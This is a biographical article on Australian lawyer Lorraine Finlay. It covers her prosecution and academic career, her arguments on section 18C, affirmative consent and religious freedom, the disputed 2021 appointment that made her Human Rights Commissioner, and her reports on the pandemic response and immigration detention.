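# Lorraine Finlay's career as prosecutor, law lecturer and Australian Human Rights Commissioner

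## Legal training, prosecution work and university teaching

Lorraine Finlay is an Australian lawyer who was the country's Human Rights Commissioner from 22 November 2021 to November 2026. Before that, she was a state prosecutor in Western Australia and then taught law at Murdoch University in Perth for more than a decade. Earlier she had worked at the High Court of Australia, and just before her appointment she was advising on human trafficking in Southeast Asia. She had also written on contested public questions and held posts in the Liberal Party, Australia's main centre-right party. Watson (2026), in *Dr Lorraine Finlay to leave Human Rights Commission*, reported on 10 November that she would leave at the end of her term.

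### The office she later held

The Australian Human Rights Commission is Australia's national human rights body. The federal government funds it, but it operates independently. It has a president and specialist commissioners for race, sex, disability, age, children, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander social justice. The Human Rights Commissioner covers the rights that have no specialist commissioner, chiefly freedom of speech, religion, movement and association. *Human Rights Commissioner*, the Commission's official biography of Finlay, also lists business and human rights, modern slavery, emergency responses, asylum seekers and refugees, and technology. In 2021, rights advocates told OUTinPerth, a Perth news site for LGBTIQ+ readers, that the portfolio had also included LGBTIQ+ rights since at least the 1990s, because there had never been a commissioner solely for those rights.

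The Commission's powers come mainly from the Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986. It can inquire into federal conduct that may breach the human rights treaties Australia has joined. It can also examine laws, advise the government on new ones, report to the Attorney-General and run education programs. With a court's permission, it can make arguments in a case that raises a human rights issue. A commissioner works with these same powers. Nobody at the Commission can strike down a law or make a rule that binds a department, a company or a citizen.

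In 1992 Parliament tried to give the Commission's determinations more force by amending the Racial Discrimination Act 1975 so that the Federal Court could register them, after which they took effect like court orders. The High Court struck down the scheme in 1995, in *Brandy v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (the Commission's name at the time), because the Constitution reserves judicial power for courts. Since then the Commission has handled complaints by conciliation, in which it tries to help the two sides agree. If that fails, a person with a discrimination complaint has to go to court.

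A commissioner can investigate and publish. Sev Ozdowski, who held the office from 2000 to 2005, ran a national inquiry into children in immigration detention. His 2004 report, *A Last Resort?*, recommended that the government release the children, but he had no power to order their release.

Australia also has no federal Human Rights Act, which would write human rights into Australian law, and the Commission campaigns for one. Bob Hawke's Labor government proposed a bill of rights in 1983, then in 1985 split it from the legislation for the new Commission. Only the Commission's legislation passed. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have since passed human rights statutes, but these do not bind the federal government. Federal protection comes from a few constitutional guarantees, the common law, and the Acts against discrimination by race, sex, disability and age. Someone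 who thinks a federal department has violated their freedom of association, for example, usually cannot sue under a federal statute for a breach of that right itself. A Human Rights Commissioner who agrees with them has to persuade the government or Parliament to act.

Commissioners could once serve several terms, but according to Watson, changes made in 2022 cap a commissioner's total service at seven years. Under that cap, Finlay could have stayed for at most two more years.

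### Degrees, the High Court and the prosecutor's office

Finlay earned two undergraduate degrees with first-class honours at the University of Western Australia in Perth, one in law and one in arts with a focus on political science. She then worked at the High Court, Australia's final court of appeal and the final authority on its Constitution. She was a legal research officer there first and then a judges' associate, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Commissioner, Ms Lorraine Finlay*, an earlier version of the biography. An associate is a lawyer, usually early in their career, who works directly for a judge and helps with research and draft judgments. OUTinPerth reported that she spent two years as associate to Justice Dyson Heydon.

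She was also a state prosecutor with Western Australia's Office of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which prosecutes serious crimes under state law. When critics attacked her views on consent law in 2021, she said this work had shown her the importance of listening to victims. The biographies give no dates for the prosecution job or the High Court posts. Heydon joined the Court in 2003 and Murdoch hired Finlay in 2010, so at least the associateship must fall between those years.

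As a Singapura Scholar, Finlay completed a dual master's degree in law at New York University, where she majored in justice and human rights, and the National University of Singapore, where she majored in international and comparative law.

The doctorate came much later. The Commission's more recent biography lists a PhD in law from the University of Queensland, with no subject or year. The earlier one, from the start of her term, lists no PhD and gives her title as "Ms". By November 2026 she was "Dr Finlay". She most likely finished the degree while she was commissioner, so it was not one of her qualifications when the government chose her.

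### Murdoch, Geneva and the ASEAN mission

Finlay joined Murdoch University's law school as a lecturer in 2010. The university's *Australia's next Human Rights Commissioner* records that she taught constitutional law, criminal law and the international protection of human rights. She did some of this teaching in Geneva, which hosts the United Nations Human Rights Council and most of the committees that monitor human rights treaties. Murdoch ran an international human rights law program there, which the Commission also highlighted in *Commission welcomes appointment of Human Rights Commissioner* (2021). Finlay's teaching and research won university and national awards.

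By 2021 she held two other positions alongside the Murdoch one. She was an adjunct senior lecturer at the Sydney campus of the University of Notre Dame Australia, and Senior Human Trafficking Specialist with the Australian Mission to ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. In the second role, which was within the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, she worked on cooperation between governments in the region against trafficking and modern slavery. Of all her jobs before 2021, this one overlaps most with the commissioner's portfolio, which includes modern slavery.

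Alongside her paid work, she volunteered on the executive committee of the National Council of Women of Western Australia from 2011 to 2019 and on the board of the Ishar Multicultural Women's Health Service from 2013 to 2018.

The Commission's first biography of Finlay described her as a specialist in "human rights and public law". Murdoch tended to call her a constitutional lawyer when it put her forward to the media, and the piece of her academic work with the clearest practical result is on constitutional law.

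### The article on dual citizens in state parliaments

Section 44(i) of the Australian Constitution bars dual citizens from the federal parliament. In 2017 and 2018 it forced out a series of members who turned out to hold a second citizenship, often through a parent or by birth abroad. In May 2018 the High Court ruled that Senator Katy Gallagher was ineligible, and four members of the lower house resigned soon afterwards. In Murdoch University's *Federal MPs should have known their time was up*, Finlay called the ruling unsurprising and said the court had only clarified its existing test. She accepted that there were arguments for making the section work better, which would take a referendum, but thought undivided loyalty from national politicians "probably isn't too much to ask".

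Most commentary assumed that the trouble stopped at the federal parliament. Finlay questioned this in *Think the dual citizenship saga does not affect state parliamentarians*, an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. (Murdoch reposted it. SBS News, in *State politicians not safe as dual citizenship crisis rolls on*, ran a version with a note that she was president of the Liberal Women's Council in Western Australia.)

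Finlay accepted the usual point that state constitutions contain no general ban on dual citizens, so a dual citizen can win a state seat. But she thought people had overlooked what might happen to that member afterwards. In New South Wales, Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania, she wrote, a member's seat becomes vacant if the member does any act that acknowledges allegiance to a foreign power, so a member could lose the seat by using a second citizenship, though not merely by holding one.

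Everything then depends on what counts as an acknowledgement of allegiance. On a plain reading, Finlay argued, it covers any positive act by which a person relies on a right that comes with foreign citizenship, however trivial. Her examples were travelling on a foreign passport and renewing one. She had three supports for this reading:

- The constitutional scholar Gerard Carney had suggested almost 20 years earlier that a member who renewed or applied for a foreign passport would lose the seat.
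- A New South Wales parliamentary committee had recommended in 1998 that the state repeal its version of the rule.
- South Australia had amended its constitution in 1994 so that members would not lose their seats merely for acquiring or using a foreign passport. Finlay reasoned that nobody would write such an exception unless the ordinary rule caught passports.

She acknowledged that no state court had tested the point, that she knew of no particular evidence that a sitting member was in breach, and that Queensland's parliament could vote to overlook a trivial lapse. She proposed that the affected states should at least set up a public register of members' citizenships, as the federal parliament had done the year before.

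In Western Australia, the rule is section 38(f) of the *Constitution Acts Amendment Act 1899*, which applies only to what a member does after being elected. The first part covers a member who takes an oath or "makes any declaration or acknowledgment of allegiance, obedience, or adherence" to a foreign power. The second covers a member who does something that may make them a foreign citizen or give them a foreign citizen's rights. In either case the seat "shall thereupon become vacant". This requires no vote or court order, so on Finlay's reading a member could lose a seat at an airport passport desk without anyone noticing.

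The state government read the section more narrowly. Its Solicitor General advised that a problem would arise only if members applied for or acquired dual citizenship after their election, according to SBS News' *WA MPs in dual citizenship spotlight*. Premier Mark McGowan said he knew of nobody who had done that. He reluctantly agreed that the government could make some enquiries and said the state could change the law if it had to, but he did not want "a feeding frenzy of angst" over people with a grandmother born abroad. The acting opposition leader, Liza Harvey, said one Liberal member had held a foreign passport since before that parliament but had never used it to travel overseas.

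Both readings have some merit. The government's fits the second part of section 38(f) well, since a member who is already an Italian citizen, for example, gains no new status by renewing an Italian passport. It fits the first part less well, because the word "acknowledgment" must mean something. One could reply that oaths, declarations and acknowledgments are all formal statements of loyalty, and that a traveller who hands over a passport makes no such statement. Finlay's South Australian argument is also weaker than it looks, because parliaments often add exceptions just to remove a doubt. The 1994 amendment shows that legislators there saw a risk, but not how a court would have ruled. Still, she only needed to claim that the risk was real, and the evidence for that was decent.

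She also kept working on the federal section. After the 2019 election, she and Hussein Al Asedy, a Murdoch law student, questioned in *But Wait … There's More* whether some newly elected federal members were eligible to sit. An academic article with the same title appeared in the *University of Western Australia Law Review*. It treats two of the grounds in section 44(i), acknowledging foreign allegiance and holding foreign citizenship, as relatively clear. The remaining ground covers people who are merely entitled to the rights or privileges of a foreign citizen.

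The state article led the Procedure and Privileges Committee of the Legislative Council, Western Australia's upper house, to open an inquiry into section 38(f). Murdoch credited the inquiry entirely to Finlay's article. A university has an interest in saying so, but the title of the committee's report supports the claim. The Parliament of Western Australia lists the report, dated 24 November 2020, as *Do we need to think again?*, which echoes her headline.

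The committee found the section imprecise and said that Parliament needed to act, as Murdoch University reported in *Murdoch academic’s analysis prompts recommendation for law changes*. This was not a ruling that a passport holder would lose the seat. The committee recommended an express exception for acquiring or using a foreign passport or travel document, much like South Australia's. It also recommended letting the two houses disregard a disqualifying act in certain circumstances, like the Queensland provision in Finlay's article. This second change would fill a gap, because section 39 of the Act lets the houses forgive a member who has taken a prohibited office and then given it up, but doesn't cover foreign allegiance. Finlay's citizenship register is not among the recommendations that Murdoch reported.

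The committee wanted the next state parliament, to be elected in March 2021, to fix the law. Finlay urged every party to commit to doing so, to avoid court challenges and costly by-elections. The state's consolidated text of the Act, current to 9 September 2021, still has the old wording of section 38(f) and shows no amendment to any part of section 38 since 2009. By 9 September 2021, the federal government had already named Finlay as the next Human Rights Commissioner.

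## Public arguments and party politics before 2021

While she taught at Murdoch, Finlay wrote for think tanks and opinion sites, mostly about laws she thought restricted individual freedom or gave judges too much power. For most of those years she also held office in the Liberal Party.

### Section 18C and the section 18D exemptions

Paul Keating's Labor government added section 18C to the Racial Discrimination Act in 1995. The section makes an act unlawful if it is reasonably likely, in all the circumstances, to "offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate" a person or group, and is done because of the race, colour or national or ethnic origin of some or all of those people. It covers only acts done "otherwise than in private", such as publishing an article or shouting in a street. A breach is a civil wrong, not a crime, and complaints go first to the Commission for conciliation.

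Section 18D exempts speech made "reasonably and in good faith" in artistic works, genuine academic or scientific discussion, other debate in the public interest, accurate reports, and fair comment that the commentator believes.

The campaign against 18C grew after 2011, when the Federal Court ruled against newspaper columnist Andrew Bolt over two articles about fair-skinned Aboriginal people. Tony Abbott, then leader of the opposition, promised in 2012 to repeal the section "in its current form". He dropped the plan as prime minister in 2014. In 2016, after losing office, he called 18C "clearly a bad law".

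### The constitutional case in *No Offence Intended*

In April 2016 Finlay published *No Offence Intended: Why 18C is Wrong* with the legal scholars Joshua Forrester and Augusto Zimmermann. Politicians had argued for years about whether Parliament should repeal section 18C, but the three thought too few people had asked whether Parliament had the power to pass it. They summarised their answer in *Policy* (2016), the magazine of the Centre for Independent Studies, a free-market think tank in Sydney.

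Their first ground was that 18C exceeds federal power. Parliament can legislate only on subjects the Constitution gives it, including external affairs, which allows it to carry out treaties. The treaty behind 18C is the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. A law that relies on a treaty has to conform to it, and they argued that 18C goes well beyond the convention because international law recognises no right not to be offended.

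The second ground was the implied freedom of political communication. In the early 1990s the High Court reasoned that the Constitution sets up elected government, which can't work unless voters and politicians can speak freely about politics. The freedom limits the laws that Parliament can make but gives nobody a personal right. Finlay set out the High Court's test, as it stood in 2015, in lecture slides that share the book's title, *No Offence Intended*. A court asks whether the law burdens political communication, whether its purpose and means are compatible with representative government, and whether it is "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to that purpose. The book argued that 18C restricted speech disproportionately because it reached words that merely upset people.

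The first ground conflicted with *Toben v Jones*, a 2003 case about Holocaust denial in which the Full Federal Court held that the external affairs power supported the section. A law can implement a treaty without copying its wording, and the convention obliges governments to act against racial discrimination in general as well as against incitement. The High Court had not ruled on either ground when the book came out, so both arguments were still open. At least one judge has since rejected the second, ruling at first instance in a 2024 Federal Court case against Senator Pauline Hanson.

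### Whether courts apply 18C only to serious harm

Both grounds are much stronger if "offend" has its everyday meaning, but defenders of 18C say it does not. In *18C*, the Executive Council of Australian Jewry (ECAJ) cited a 2001 Federal Court judgment that the conduct must have "profound and serious effects, not to be likened to mere slights". Courts also apply an objective test, so a complainant's unusual sensitivity does not count. The ECAJ says section 18D has defeated claims many times. The section 18D defence failed in the Bolt case because the judge found errors of fact and distortions in the articles.

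Finlay's main answer was that the harm happens long before judgment. The Commission had received 838 complaints under 18C in six years. Most settled in private, and people had to spend time and money defending themselves even against complaints that failed. Others, she argued, avoided subjects for fear of a complaint. The ECAJ drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures, since only one of 77 complaints in 2015–16 went to court. The two sets of figures are compatible, and neither measures how many people kept quiet. They do show that the Commission's procedure mattered far more to the typical respondent than any court ruling.

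Her best example was a complaint against students at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT). A staff member had asked some of them to leave a computer room reserved for Indigenous students, and they wrote about it on Facebook. One wrote that the university was fighting segregation with segregation. A court dismissed the case in late 2016, more than three years after the posts. In a second article for *Policy* (2017), based on a talk to a libertarian conference, Finlay said the Commission had denied the students basic due process.

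She doubted that 18D protected speech enough. In her slides she questioned the requirement of reasonableness and good faith, the place of truth as a defence, and the way the two sections reverse the usual order of right and restriction, which seems to mean that the law first prohibits the speech and the speaker must then justify it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Freedom of Speech and Racial vilification*, a speech given while the Abbott government was preparing its reforms, was more favourable and called 18D a rare statutory protection for expression in Australia. The ECAJ compared 18C with defamation law, which nobody campaigns to abolish. But truth is a complete defence to defamation and isn't one under 18C, so the comparison slightly supports Finlay's argument.

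If judges have narrowed the section to serious cases, its text is misleading, and anyone who reads the Act to find out what they may say will be more cautious than they need to be. That is a reason to rewrite the section, though not obviously to repeal it. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The right to free speech and the prohibition against discrimination* criticised Abbott for ignoring 18D, but said that some groups that supported hate speech laws, including the centre and Liberty Victoria, had accepted that 18C might need amending.

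### The 2017 reforms and whose standards apply

In 2017 Parliament made it easier for the Commission to dismiss weak complaints but did not change the wording of 18C. The ECAJ had wanted this because it thought the QUT case had exposed a fault in the complaints process. Finlay welcomed the new procedures but said they left "a bad law in place". By then she was calling 18C "morally wrong" as well as invalid, arguing that free speech is worth little unless it protects difficult remarks about controversial topics.

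Finlay was particularly unhappy that Parliament had rejected a change to the legal test. Courts ask how a reasonable member of the targeted group would react, and the government's bill would have had them consider a reasonable member of the Australian community instead. Finlay argued that the existing test makes the legality of a remark depend on who says it and to whom, and so treats Australians differently according to race. She called this "an Orwellian approach to fighting racism". She believed that racist ideas lose when people can hear and answer them, and that a ban only hides them.

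The ECAJ replied that the average Australian may not know enough about a minority to judge what would seriously hurt its members. A community standard would also work worst for unpopular minorities, who need the section most. This argument is persuasive in many cases, because outsiders' reaction to a slur is a poor guide to its effect if they don't know the history it draws on. The existing test also doesn't favour any particular race, since it applies to whichever group the speaker targeted. But Finlay is right that the same words can be lawful about one group and unlawful about another.

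Members of the parliamentary committee on human rights repeatedly asked witnesses which offensive things they wanted to say. Finlay thought the question was improper. She wrote that nobody has to explain how they will vote before they receive a ballot paper, and that speech should be no different. She also told her own side that it was becoming an "echo chamber" and needed to listen to people who supported 18C.

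### Affirmative consent

In 2018 the ABC television program *Four Corners* told the story of Saxon Mullins, who had accused a man of raping her in Sydney. A jury convicted him, but an appeal court overturned the verdict, and a judge acquitted him at a second trial. The judge accepted that Mullins had not consented, but did not accept that the man had lacked reasonable grounds to think she had. The New South Wales government then asked the state's Law Reform Commission to review the law. Pru Goward, the minister for the prevention of domestic violence and sexual assault, wanted affirmative consent, which she described as a duty to "explicitly ask for permission".

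Finlay set out her objections in *No enthusiasm for enthusiastic consent reforms* (The Spectator Australia, 2018). Under the existing law, the prosecution had to prove that the complainant did not consent and that the accused knew it, and an accused with reasonable grounds for believing the complainant consented was not guilty. She argued that an affirmative standard reverses this burden. If someone has to establish consent to avoid liability, the law presumes there was none and treats all sex as unlawful until proven otherwise, which she wrote contradicts the presumption of innocence.

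Her practical objection was that people don't behave this way. She argued that the standard would turn ordinary encounters into legal risks, blur the line between bad sex and crime, and allow a person who regretted an encounter to reinterpret it afterwards as one without consent. Most of her evidence was American. A Tennessee judge had found that a university's affirmative standard improperly made a student disprove an accusation, and 28 Harvard law professors had opposed a new sexual harassment policy at their university. In 2016 the American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, had declined to put the standard in its model criminal code. She also quoted the journalist Ezra Klein, who supported such a law while admitting that it made "too much" count as assault.

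Reformers answered that she had confused the definition of consent with the burden of proof. An affirmative standard changes the definition, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was no consent. Theft law works similarly. An owner's silence isn't permission to take a car, yet the prosecution must prove that the owner didn't agree.

This reply refutes her main legal argument as she stated it. Her American examples don't change that, because the California and New York laws she mentioned govern discipline at colleges, where the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal court. The Tennessee ruling is a good warning about making the accused prove consent, but an affirmative standard doesn't require that. Tasmania, whose criminal code had contained a version of affirmative consent since 2004, would have been a closer comparison, but Finlay's article doesn't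 discuss it.

New South Wales passed its reform in late 2021, and it took effect in June 2022. Under the new law, a person does not consent if they say or do nothing to communicate consent. An accused person's belief in consent is not reasonable unless the accused said or did something, at the time or within a reasonable time before, to find out whether the other person consented. The law is less strict than Goward's description because actions count as well as words. The prosecution must still prove that there was no consent and that the accused knew this, which includes believing in consent without reasonable grounds. The accused carries a burden of proof only under a narrow exception for someone who took no step to check, who must prove that a cognitive or mental health impairment was a substantial cause of that failure.

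Some of Finlay's practical concerns still apply. A person who sincerely misread a situation and did nothing to check can no longer rely on that mistaken belief, however natural it was. Supporters of the law see this effect as its purpose. Defendants may also feel more pressure to give evidence about what they said or did.

### Religious freedom without a bill of rights

Shortly before Australia legalised same-sex marriage in December 2017, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull appointed a panel under Philip Ruddock, a former Liberal attorney-general, to examine whether the law adequately protected religious freedom. Finlay co-wrote a submission to the panel. Passages that OUTinPerth later published say there was "an unjustifiable imbalance" in favour of anti-discrimination law, and that Australia treated religious freedom as a "secondary" right when it should have had the same weight as equality.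 As evidence of this low priority, the submission noted that Turnbull had professed a strong belief in religious freedom but left its protection until after the marriage law had passed.

The submission gave six examples from the marriage debate, all about LGBTIQ+ discrimination, and predicted that such cases would multiply. It proposed amending state and federal anti-discrimination laws to "strike a better balance". Six disputes from one heated campaign are weak evidence for a claim about the whole body of law. Federal law already exempted religious schools and other religious bodies from parts of the Sex Discrimination Act. In its submission, *Religious freedom review*, the Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, warned the panel against permitting discrimination that was currently unlawful and said the new marriage law had struck an appropriate balance.

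On Line Opinion published Finlay's article "Religious Freedom Act should be opposed as a back-door Bill of Rights" on 6 August 2018, according to the site's *Lorraine Finlay* page. She wanted more religious freedom but, as the title suggests, objected to this kind of law. A Religious Freedom Act would state a general right, which courts would then have to weigh against other rights case by case, as they do under a bill of rights. If Parliament amended anti-discrimination law instead, it would do the weighing itself and write down each exemption. The submission had called amendment "a much better way to proceed", probably in comparison with a Religious Freedom Act.

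In the 2016 *Policy* article, Finlay and her co-authors explained their distrust of bills of rights. They wrote that courts are poorly equipped to make public policy, and that voters should settle fundamental questions through Parliament or a referendum. They cited Canada as a warning. Judges there had relied on the constitutional Charter of Rights and Freedoms to strike down limits on tobacco advertising and give all prisoners the vote. Yet they had twice let a hate speech law stand, and Canada's Parliament finally repealed it in 2013. That law was a civil provision, and Canada still has a criminal one. This is a good argument for someone who cares most about free speech, because the Charter had given judges more power without securing the freedom Finlay wanted.

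It applies less well to the human rights statutes that Australian states have passed. Under Victoria's, for example, a court can interpret a law in line with human rights or declare that it cannot, but it can't strike the law down. In the Australian Catholic University's *Do We Need New Laws to Protect Religious Freedom in Australia*, the Jesuit lawyer Frank Brennan recalled chairing a national consultation that recommended a federal Human Rights Act. Conservative religious leaders had strongly opposed it, and he thought they might now have reason to reconsider.

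Many of the institutions that had fought a bill of rights ten years earlier now wanted a law for religious freedom, according to *Religious freedom* (2018), published by the University of Melbourne's Pursuit. The Centre for Independent Studies (2018), the think tank behind *Policy*, published a paper that month arguing that Australia needed more formal protections. Finlay was more consistent than these allies. She was also at odds with her future employer, the Commission, which had recommended a federal Religious Freedom Act in 1998 (Patrick 2019).

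The Expert Panel's *Religious Freedom Review* (2018), which went to Turnbull in May and became public that December, partly matched what she wanted. It did not recommend a Religious Freedom Act. But it found that Australians generally enjoyed a high degree of religious freedom, and its main proposal for federal law was a ban on discrimination based on religion rather than looser rules for religious bodies.

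Her views on judges fit less comfortably with her case against 18C. Judges developed the doctrine of an implied freedom of political communication, as the law professor James Allan, another opponent of 18C, had complained in his review of the book. Finlay and her co-authors replied that the doctrine was now settled law and that nobody could discuss 18C's validity without it. That was a fair reply, but they also urged opponents to use "the constitutional tools" of the High Court because Parliament would not act, and so asked judges to overrule Parliament on a contested question of policy. By 2017 she leaned towards repeal by Parliament, seeing "significant force" in the view that it was more democratic, though she would still have encouraged a suitable court challenge.

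### Party office, quotas and the Voice

Finlay was president of the Liberal Women's Council in Western Australia from at least 2011 until 2018, according to Crikey, an online news outlet that was sharply critical of her. There were rumours in 2015 that she would seek the federal seat of Canning. She stood unsuccessfully for the state's upper house in March 2017, when Labor won by a landslide.

As president she opposed gender quotas, and in March 2015 she published an article called "The case against quotas in Victoria". Liberals who reject quotas usually say that the party should choose candidates on merit, but some senior women in the party had lost patience with that argument. Judith Troeth, a former Liberal senator, wrote in *"Merit" isn't working, so it's time to introduce quotas* (2015) that she had come to support quotas after years of small gains. Women made up only 22.6% of Liberal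 parliamentarians at about that time, according to ANU's *The case for quotas in politics*, although the party had long reserved places for women in its own organisation. In Victoria, half of many senior party posts were reserved for women. Opponents therefore needed to explain why merit ruled out quotas for candidates but not for party posts.

Finlay also opposed an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, a proposed body through which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people would advise on laws and policies that affect them. Crikey reported that she appeared in an advertisement from the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, and called the Voice "political segregation". Her objection resembles her argument about the 18C test, that the law should not treat citizens differently by race. Supporters replied that the Voice would recognise the country's first peoples, and that "segregation"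 was a strange word for a body that could only give advice and would not take away anyone's vote. The Commission supported the Voice.

In her 2017 *Policy* article, Finlay wrote that the government would soon choose a new president for the Commission. She hoped for someone who would push through "fundamental reform" rather than a compromise candidate picked to avoid controversy. That same year, the Institute of Public Affairs named Finlay as one of its preferred candidates for the Commission.

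## The 2021 appointment and the five-year term

In September 2021 Michaelia Cash, the Attorney-General in Scott Morrison's Coalition government, announced that Finlay would succeed Edward Santow as Human Rights Commissioner. Santow's five-year term had expired earlier that year, and Finlay's would start on 22 November. SBS News, in *Who is Lorraine Finlay, Australia's new Human Rights Commissioner?*, quoted Cash as saying that Finlay would protect and promote "traditional rights and freedoms". Rosalind Croucher, the Commission's president, said she and her colleagues looked forward to working with Finlay.

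### The objections and the replies

Cash chose Finlay without advertising the job. Hugh de Kretser, then executive director of the Human Rights Law Centre, complained that there were no objective criteria and that nobody else had a chance to apply. A Coalition government had drawn similar criticism in 2013, when it hand-picked Tim Wilson for the same role. Governments had recruited openly for the Commission since then.

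De Kretser's complaint was about Cash, not Finlay. "We don't prejudge Ms Finlay's contribution to the commission," he told OUTinPerth, but he wanted to know how Cash had decided she was the best person for the job. He cited the international standards for national human rights institutions, under which a government should publicise vacancies, consult broadly and assess candidates against public criteria fixed in advance.

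He also told SBS News that a bad process was bad for the candidate, and he had a point. The social researcher Rebecca Huntley wrote in The Guardian that the appointment was a "gobsmacking gear shift" towards a country where expertise hardly mattered. This was harsh on someone who had taught human rights law for years, and Wilson had already come to the job from the Institute of Public Affairs. But Finlay couldn't reply that she had beaten other candidates, because she hadn't competed with anyone for the post.

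Other critics objected to Finlay herself, regardless of how Cash had selected her. just.equal Australia, an LGBTIQ+ rights group, pointed to the religious freedom submission she had co-written for the Ruddock panel. Its spokesperson, Rodney Croome, feared that she would work to weaken protections against discrimination "at every opportunity". The group asked the Commission not to give her responsibility for LGBTIQ+ rights, which earlier Human Rights Commissioners had held, and asked the federal government for a dedicated LGBTIQ+ commissioner. The government has not created one. The Australian Human Rights Commission's most recent biography of Finlay does not list LGBTIQ+ rights among her responsibilities, though the group's request may not be the reason.

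Grace Tame, a campaigner for survivors of sexual assault and the 2021 Australian of the Year, called the appointment a "grave mistake" because Finlay had opposed affirmative consent laws. Mark Dreyfus, Labor's legal affairs spokesperson, said right-wing extremism was rising and Australia needed to strengthen its protections against racist hate speech. He asked what the government was trying to achieve by giving someone with Finlay's published views a "very, very powerful position".

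Finlay replied to Tame on Twitter that her views on affirmative consent were about "one specific law reform issue", and that people could disagree about it while sharing a firm commitment to condemning violence and protecting victims. She put off interviews until closer to November. Cash told the ABC it was "completely unfounded" to suggest that Finlay would be anything but a fierce advocate for women. Wilson, by then a Liberal MP, said that a Human Rights Commissioner's job was to foster debate and that the public needed to hear diverse voices.

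Finlay's reply was fair but incomplete. Someone can oppose a definition of consent because they worry about wrongful convictions and still care just as much about victims. But Tame thought the definition itself protected victims, and Finlay didn't address that argument in her reply. None of these replies addressed de Kretser's complaint either. Wilson gave a reason to want a commissioner with contentious views, but no reason to stop other people from applying.

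Dreyfus exaggerated the power of the office. The commissioner can't change the law or handle complaints under section 18C, which go to the Commission's president. Finlay would mainly control what she investigated and what she said in public, so any test of the 2021 predictions has to examine those choices.

### Accreditation and the 2022 law

De Kretser's objection soon became a practical problem for the Commission. In 2022 the accreditation committee of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions put off renewing the Commission's A rating because it was concerned about how Australian governments selected commissioners. The alliance periodically reviews each country's institution against the Paris Principles, standards that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. An A rating lets an institution speak at the UN Human Rights Council in its own right.

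Labor won the federal election in May 2022, and Dreyfus became Attorney-General. Parliament changed the law later that year, and the Acts that create the commissioners now require every appointment to be "merit-based and transparent", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Policy and guidelines*. Appointment guidelines in the library of the Asia Pacific Forum, the regional network of national human rights institutions, require the government to advertise a vacancy on several official websites and in major newspapers, unless it is reappointing the current commissioner.

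The same reform introduced the seven-year cap on service. A commissioner who hopes for another term has a reason not to annoy the government that would grant it. The cap weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, since a short second term is still possible.

The Commission kept its rating, and its *UPR Submission* (2025), written for a UN review of Australia's human rights record, describes it as an "A status" institution. The new law did not affect Finlay's existing term, so she served most of it as a commissioner whose selection would not have met the rules for new commissioners. The first sentence of *Commission welcomes new National Children's Commissioner* (2025), which announced Deb Tsorbaris's appointment, mentions the "open merit-selection process".

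De Kretser himself was appointed to an advertised position. The Attorney-General's Department invited expressions of interest in the presidency in September 2023, as the Commission announced in *Opportunities to lead Australia's human rights work* (2023). Dreyfus named him president in May 2024, and de Kretser took over from Croucher at the end of July for a five-year term, according to the Commission's *Hugh de Kretser commences as Human Rights Commission President*. Both de Kretser and Dreyfus, by then the minister responsible for the Commission, had criticised Finlay's appointment.

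### Opening priorities and the pandemic

In the Commission's *Lorraine Finlay commences term as Human Rights Commissioner*, Finlay said she would focus on the "fundamental freedoms" in her portfolio and on human trafficking and modern slavery. Her immediate concern was COVID-19. Australians had lived with "extraordinary restrictions" for 18 months, she said, and she wanted governments to restore people's rights in full and learn how to protect them in the next emergency.

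In February 2025 the Commission published *Collateral Damage*, a report Finlay co-wrote on the pandemic. More than 5,000 people contributed through a survey, interviews, workshops and a website for submitting stories, according to QLS Proctor's *Report criticises pandemic response* (2025). The report found that federal, state and territory governments had not adequately considered or protected human rights when they introduced pandemic measures. It recommended that all these governments adopt an Emergency Response Framework so that officials would consider rights while planning for an emergency, not only after it had begun.

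The complaints were fairly specific. In *National Emergencies and Human Rights*, a 2026 fact sheet, the Commission summarised them:

- Governments applied the measures inconsistently and communicated them badly.
- They did not allow reasonable exemptions or adjust the rules to local conditions.
- The measures were out of proportion to the risk.
- Governments failed to acknowledge and reduce the harm that the measures caused, both immediately and in the long term.

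This is good evidence of the kinds of harm people suffered, but weaker evidence of how common each kind was. People who send a story to a human rights body are more likely than others to have had a bad time, and the Commission said in *'Collateral Damage' Report Into Australia's COVID-19 Pandemic Response* that it had acted on consistent public requests to examine infringements of rights. Stories like these are also not enough to judge whether a restriction was proportionate, which depends on how many infections it prevented and whether a milder rule would have worked as well. The recommendation still holds, because a government can consider exemptions in advance whether or not it thinks the last lockdown was justified.

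Getting nine governments to act on it has been hard, though. State and territory governments ordered most of the lockdowns, and they don't answer to the Commission. On 18 November 2026, in the last days of Finlay's term, the Commission published another report, in which it called for human rights to be central to emergency response.

Finlay kept her 2021 promise with this work, which suited a commissioner whose main interest was individual freedom from the state. It doesn't fit the fear that she would use the office mainly against minorities. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australia must learn from COVID-19 response and prioritise human rights* (2025) stressed that the measures had harmed people of all backgrounds.

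### Immigration detention

In 2021 de Kretser said that Australia needed an independent watchdog to speak up about refugees, some of whom were entering a ninth year of indefinite detention. Finlay often did so. In 2023 she led a two-day inspection of Yongah Hill, a high-security detention centre for men in Northam, east of Perth. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Inspection report* said that part of the centre was "no longer fit for purpose" and raised serious concerns about safety and the level of care for detainees and staff.

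In April and May 2024 she led inspections of the centres that held women, including the Broadmeadows Residential Precinct in Melbourne. That December the Australian Human Rights Commission (2024) announced the findings of the resulting report, *Not Just An Afterthought*. The report found that the system widely overlooked women's rights, safety and wellbeing, which increased their risk of harassment, violence and ill health. Its 31 recommendations included safer housing, recruiting more female staff, training on women's needs, and better access to health care and education.

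Finlay wrote in an opinion article that the Department of Home Affairs had accepted or partly agreed with 11 of the 31 recommendations. She called the response cautious and urged the department to implement them all, but like Ozdowski before her, she could only document the problem, not make the department fix it. In October 2026 the Commission announced that a follow-up inspection had found that women in detention "remain an afterthought", according to its *Media releases* page.

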